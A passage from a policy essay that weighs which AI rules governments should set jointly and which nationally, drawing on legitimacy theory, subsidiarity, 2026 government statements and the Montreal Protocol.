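Voters can remove a national government that writes bad AI rules, but they have no such power over an international board, and few of them will know who sits on it. Voters in different countries also want different things. Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026) reports that in a recent poll, 80% of Europeans said careful regulation of AI was important for safety. A weak global standard that replaced the AI Act would override that preference.

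Australian voters did not choose the rules under which a Californian company trains its models, yet one of those models entered an Australian government portal. Leaving such decisions to the developer's home country gives only that country's voters a democratic say in them.

Governments also disagree about what an AI system should say. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, argued that AI should respect different civilisations and not impose uniform values (Jadama, *Chinese President Unveils 4-point Vision For AI Development, Global Governance*, 2026). The UAE told the Bridgetown summit that AI should reflect the languages and heritage of the communities it serves (WAM, *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). A common rule on how chatbots discuss religion or politics would satisfy almost nobody, and it could spread censorship. Human Rights in China's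 *hric digital rights report july 2026* (2026) warns that the political restrictions in Chinese models may influence AI systems elsewhere through China's new cooperation organisation.

This argument is a weak objection to rules on models that can design a pathogen. China and the United States disagree about what a chatbot may say about Taiwan, but neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen.

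Separate rules also let governments learn from each other. In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That last condition matters most here, although people usually quote him in favour of local rules. California and New York can safely try different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a country that leaves dangerous model weights unguarded puts everyone at risk. Governments learn little even from safe experiments unless they count incidents in the same way, so they have good reason to share definitions.

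A single authority could also make the same mistake everywhere. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. If a world regulator had approved it, as West Germany did, more children would have been injured.

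Whether many regulators are safer than one depends on how far a mistake travels. Suppose ten regulators each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous product, and their mistakes are independent. If the product harms only the countries that approve it, ten regulators make a worldwide disaster almost impossible, because all ten would have to err at once. If a single approval endangers everyone, the chance of disaster is

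1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. A single authority with a 10% error rate would fail 10% of the time, but a group whose members each had that error rate and judged independently would fail more often, because one member's mistake would be enough.

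If a world authority mistakenly bans a useful medical model, no patient anywhere can benefit from it, whereas separate regulators would probably allow it in some countries. That risk favours a short list of common prohibitions over a general power to approve models.

The need to protect military secrets is another reason to keep decisions national. An international testing body would learn which models can find flaws in weapons or power grids, and a leak would help attackers. Governments could let national agencies run the most sensitive tests under a common standard. Countries can also work together to protect secrets. In November 2026 the UAE and several other countries signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

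### Who has the right to make rules for everyone?

A useful rule still needs an author with the right to make it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when a global institution has that right. They do not think the consent of states is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often cannot afford to refuse. They also think it unrealistic to demand a world democracy first. Their own standard has several conditions:

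- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It brings benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.
- It gives outsiders enough information to judge its work and to dispute how it answers for that work.

By this standard, an AI body could be legitimate without China's approval, since only the consent of democracies counts, but it would still need China's cooperation to be effective. The comparison with feasible alternatives favors a shared body, because the present alternative includes episodes like the June shutdown, when one government's order cut off customers everywhere. The final condition is demanding, and a body that kept its testing procedures as secret as the White House has kept its framework would fail it.

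*Subsidiarity* is the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can handle them effectively. Under the EU's treaties, the Union may act in most areas only when member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves. The principle would let each country decide whether its judges may use AI to draft rulings, but it supports shared rules for dangerous models because a country cannot protect itself alone from one trained abroad.

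Subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should act only when lower ones can't do the job adequately, is a weak restraint if the higher body decides whether it has complied. In the EU, national parliaments can object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, and enough objections force the European Commission to reconsider. The Commission kept two of the first three proposals challenged this way. An AI agreement would protect national autonomy better by listing the shared body's powers narrowly than by promising that the body will respect subsidiarity.

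Some philosophers argue that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, so the principle has to include everyone the decision might affect, which often means the whole world. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample to the principle in 1974. If four men want to marry the same woman, her choice affects all of them, but none is entitled to vote on it.

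Being affected by a decision is therefore not enough to justify a vote on it. A Kenyan hospital has no right to help set the price of Juniper, the imaginary Californian model, although the price affects it. Its claim is much stronger if a decision in San Francisco exposes its patients to serious harm that they cannot avoid. The hospital might then reasonably ask for a prompt warning, compensation, and a seat for Kenya when governments set the safety standard, none of which requires a worldwide vote on each training run.

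### What governments are asking for

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). In the same speech, also covered in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. In Shenzhen on 19 November he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but admitted that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). He is defending American autonomy in particular. His administration already uses export controls to decide which foreigners may use American chips, and foreign buyers have no vote on those controls.

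The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "single set of global principles and standards", according to Business Standard. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* reports that he told the UN that fundamental decisions about AI are "too important to be left to chance", and that Britain would seek agreement on transparency and access to models. Britain has not yet put such rules into its own law, which weakens its case for asking other countries to accept them.

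The European Commission wants a global agreement but refuses to bargain over its existing laws. In the spring its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the EU's digital rulebook non-negotiable even as the Commission explored a dialogue with Washington, and members of the European Parliament attacked the plan as a back door for American influence (HotNews.ro's *„Îi pupă inelul iar și iar*). In June he said the EU had a sovereign right to regulate all economic activity on its territory, according to the Armenian news site Mitk (2026). Those remarks mostly concerned online platforms and digital taxes. On AI safety, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in September that the EU would keep pressing for international agreements and apply its own rules in the meantime (Mitk 2026). The EU can hold both positions if the agreement sets a minimum standard, but they would conflict if other countries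 insisted on one uniform rule weaker than the AI Act.

China defends sovereignty in strong terms but also calls for common tests. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) holds that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others", yet supports global standards for assessing the risks of large models. It does not explain who would apply those standards in a Chinese laboratory. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the Chinese ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to the ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The main target is American export policy. Xi Jinping complained the same month about the "overstretching" of national security in AI (WTOP News' *China's Xi calls for more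 global efforts to guide AI* (2026)).

States without frontier laboratories want both protection and access to AI's benefits. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, urged investment in local infrastructure, data and training so that countries could develop AI at home and safeguard their sovereignty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to those benefits. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

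The UAE signed that appeal too, although its position has varied. In July its AI minister urged governments to focus on AI's effects instead of individual models (Zawya's *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates*). That is hard to reconcile with testing each model before release, when it has had no effects yet.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from nearly 50 a year earlier. A country can mention AI without supporting a regulator, and Gill himself wants cooperation to make national approaches compatible "without imposing a single model".

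### Autonomy without a model of one's own

A state that rents its AI from abroad has less autonomy to lose than it has in law. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said that a country unable to control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box" (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026), so the UAE buys the best closed models and builds open ones.

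Even the UAE, which has far more money to spend than Barbados, has struggled to keep up. Al Bannai said that its Technology Innovation Institute first competed with the largest language models and then turned towards smaller, specialised ones. The biggest model in its Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 80 times as many. Small models may be enough for much business use, as Al Bannai argues, but a country that builds only these still depends on foreign suppliers when it needs the strongest system available.

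Self-reliance also increases the risk to everyone else. Al Olama expects countries to build their own models so that they are not "at the mercy of a company", but he admitted that this would create many more ways for AI to go wrong and harm people, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026).

Without a shared rule, a dependent country would often be subject to rules made by its supplier's government. It would give up little by joining an agreement, mainly the freedom to host training runs that it cannot afford. In return, it could ask for some security of supply. For example, the agreement might require the supplier's government to give notice and reasons before cutting off foreign hospitals, except during an attack. China's version of digital sovereignty would go much further by restricting export controls on chips, which the United States would almost certainly refuse.

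### Minimum standards, opt-outs and narrow rules

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is the best model for common minimum standards that countries can exceed. It limits the production and use of listed chemicals and lets any country set stricter limits. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund to help pay for the change. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. They can tighten existing limits for all members by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries. Every UN member state has joined the treaty.

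An AI agreement could copy much of this. The EU could keep its copyright rules, and the UAE could keep its "control tower", a system that every AI agent in its federal government must connect to. Deciding what to limit would be harder. Chemists knew which substances destroyed ozone and companies could develop substitutes, whereas nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a model is safe. Companies may also try to turn the shared minimum into a maximum that prevents stricter national rules, as the American industry has tried to do in its campaign to displace state laws.

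*Opt-outs* let a government join an agreement without accepting all of it. They make joining easier, but the countries that matter most may use them. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum company tax of 15%, and in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from most of its cross-border charges. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks let each state reject amendments, and the United States rejected a set in July 2025. In the example of the six states, each would gain 2.5 by opting out, so all of them might opt out, which would leave each 35 worse off.

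Opt-outs are reasonable when the country opting out bears most of the consequences, as with a rule on labelling AI-generated images. For rules on securing dangerous model weights, giving a country more time and technical help to comply would be safer than exempting it permanently.

Governments could instead confine shared rules to catastrophic risks. That would avoid most disputes about values, but a high threshold would exclude the kind of cross-border harm that has already happened. The intrusion into the Australian portal fell far below California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A treaty with the same threshold would need a separate duty to warn foreign victims of such incidents.

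On these arguments, a sensible division would look like this:

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How securely to store weights that could enable mass harm | Governments jointly, as a minimum | A theft in one country endangers all |
| Which dangerous abilities to test for | Governments jointly, with national testers | Approval by one lax regulator can expose everyone |
| How soon to warn a foreign victim | Governments jointly | The victim may have no other way to find out |
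| Political speech, copyright and public services | Each country | Values differ and most effects are local |
| Whether to set stricter conditions for local sales | Each country | Its own voters bear most of the cost |

A worldwide halt to frontier training does not fit easily into this division. It would address a danger to everyone, but it would also require countries to give up far more than better security would, and they disagree about whether the danger is real. A standards body should not be able to impose a halt under a general power to reduce risk. Governments would need to agree to it explicitly, through their legislatures where they have them, and set a date when it ends unless they renew it.
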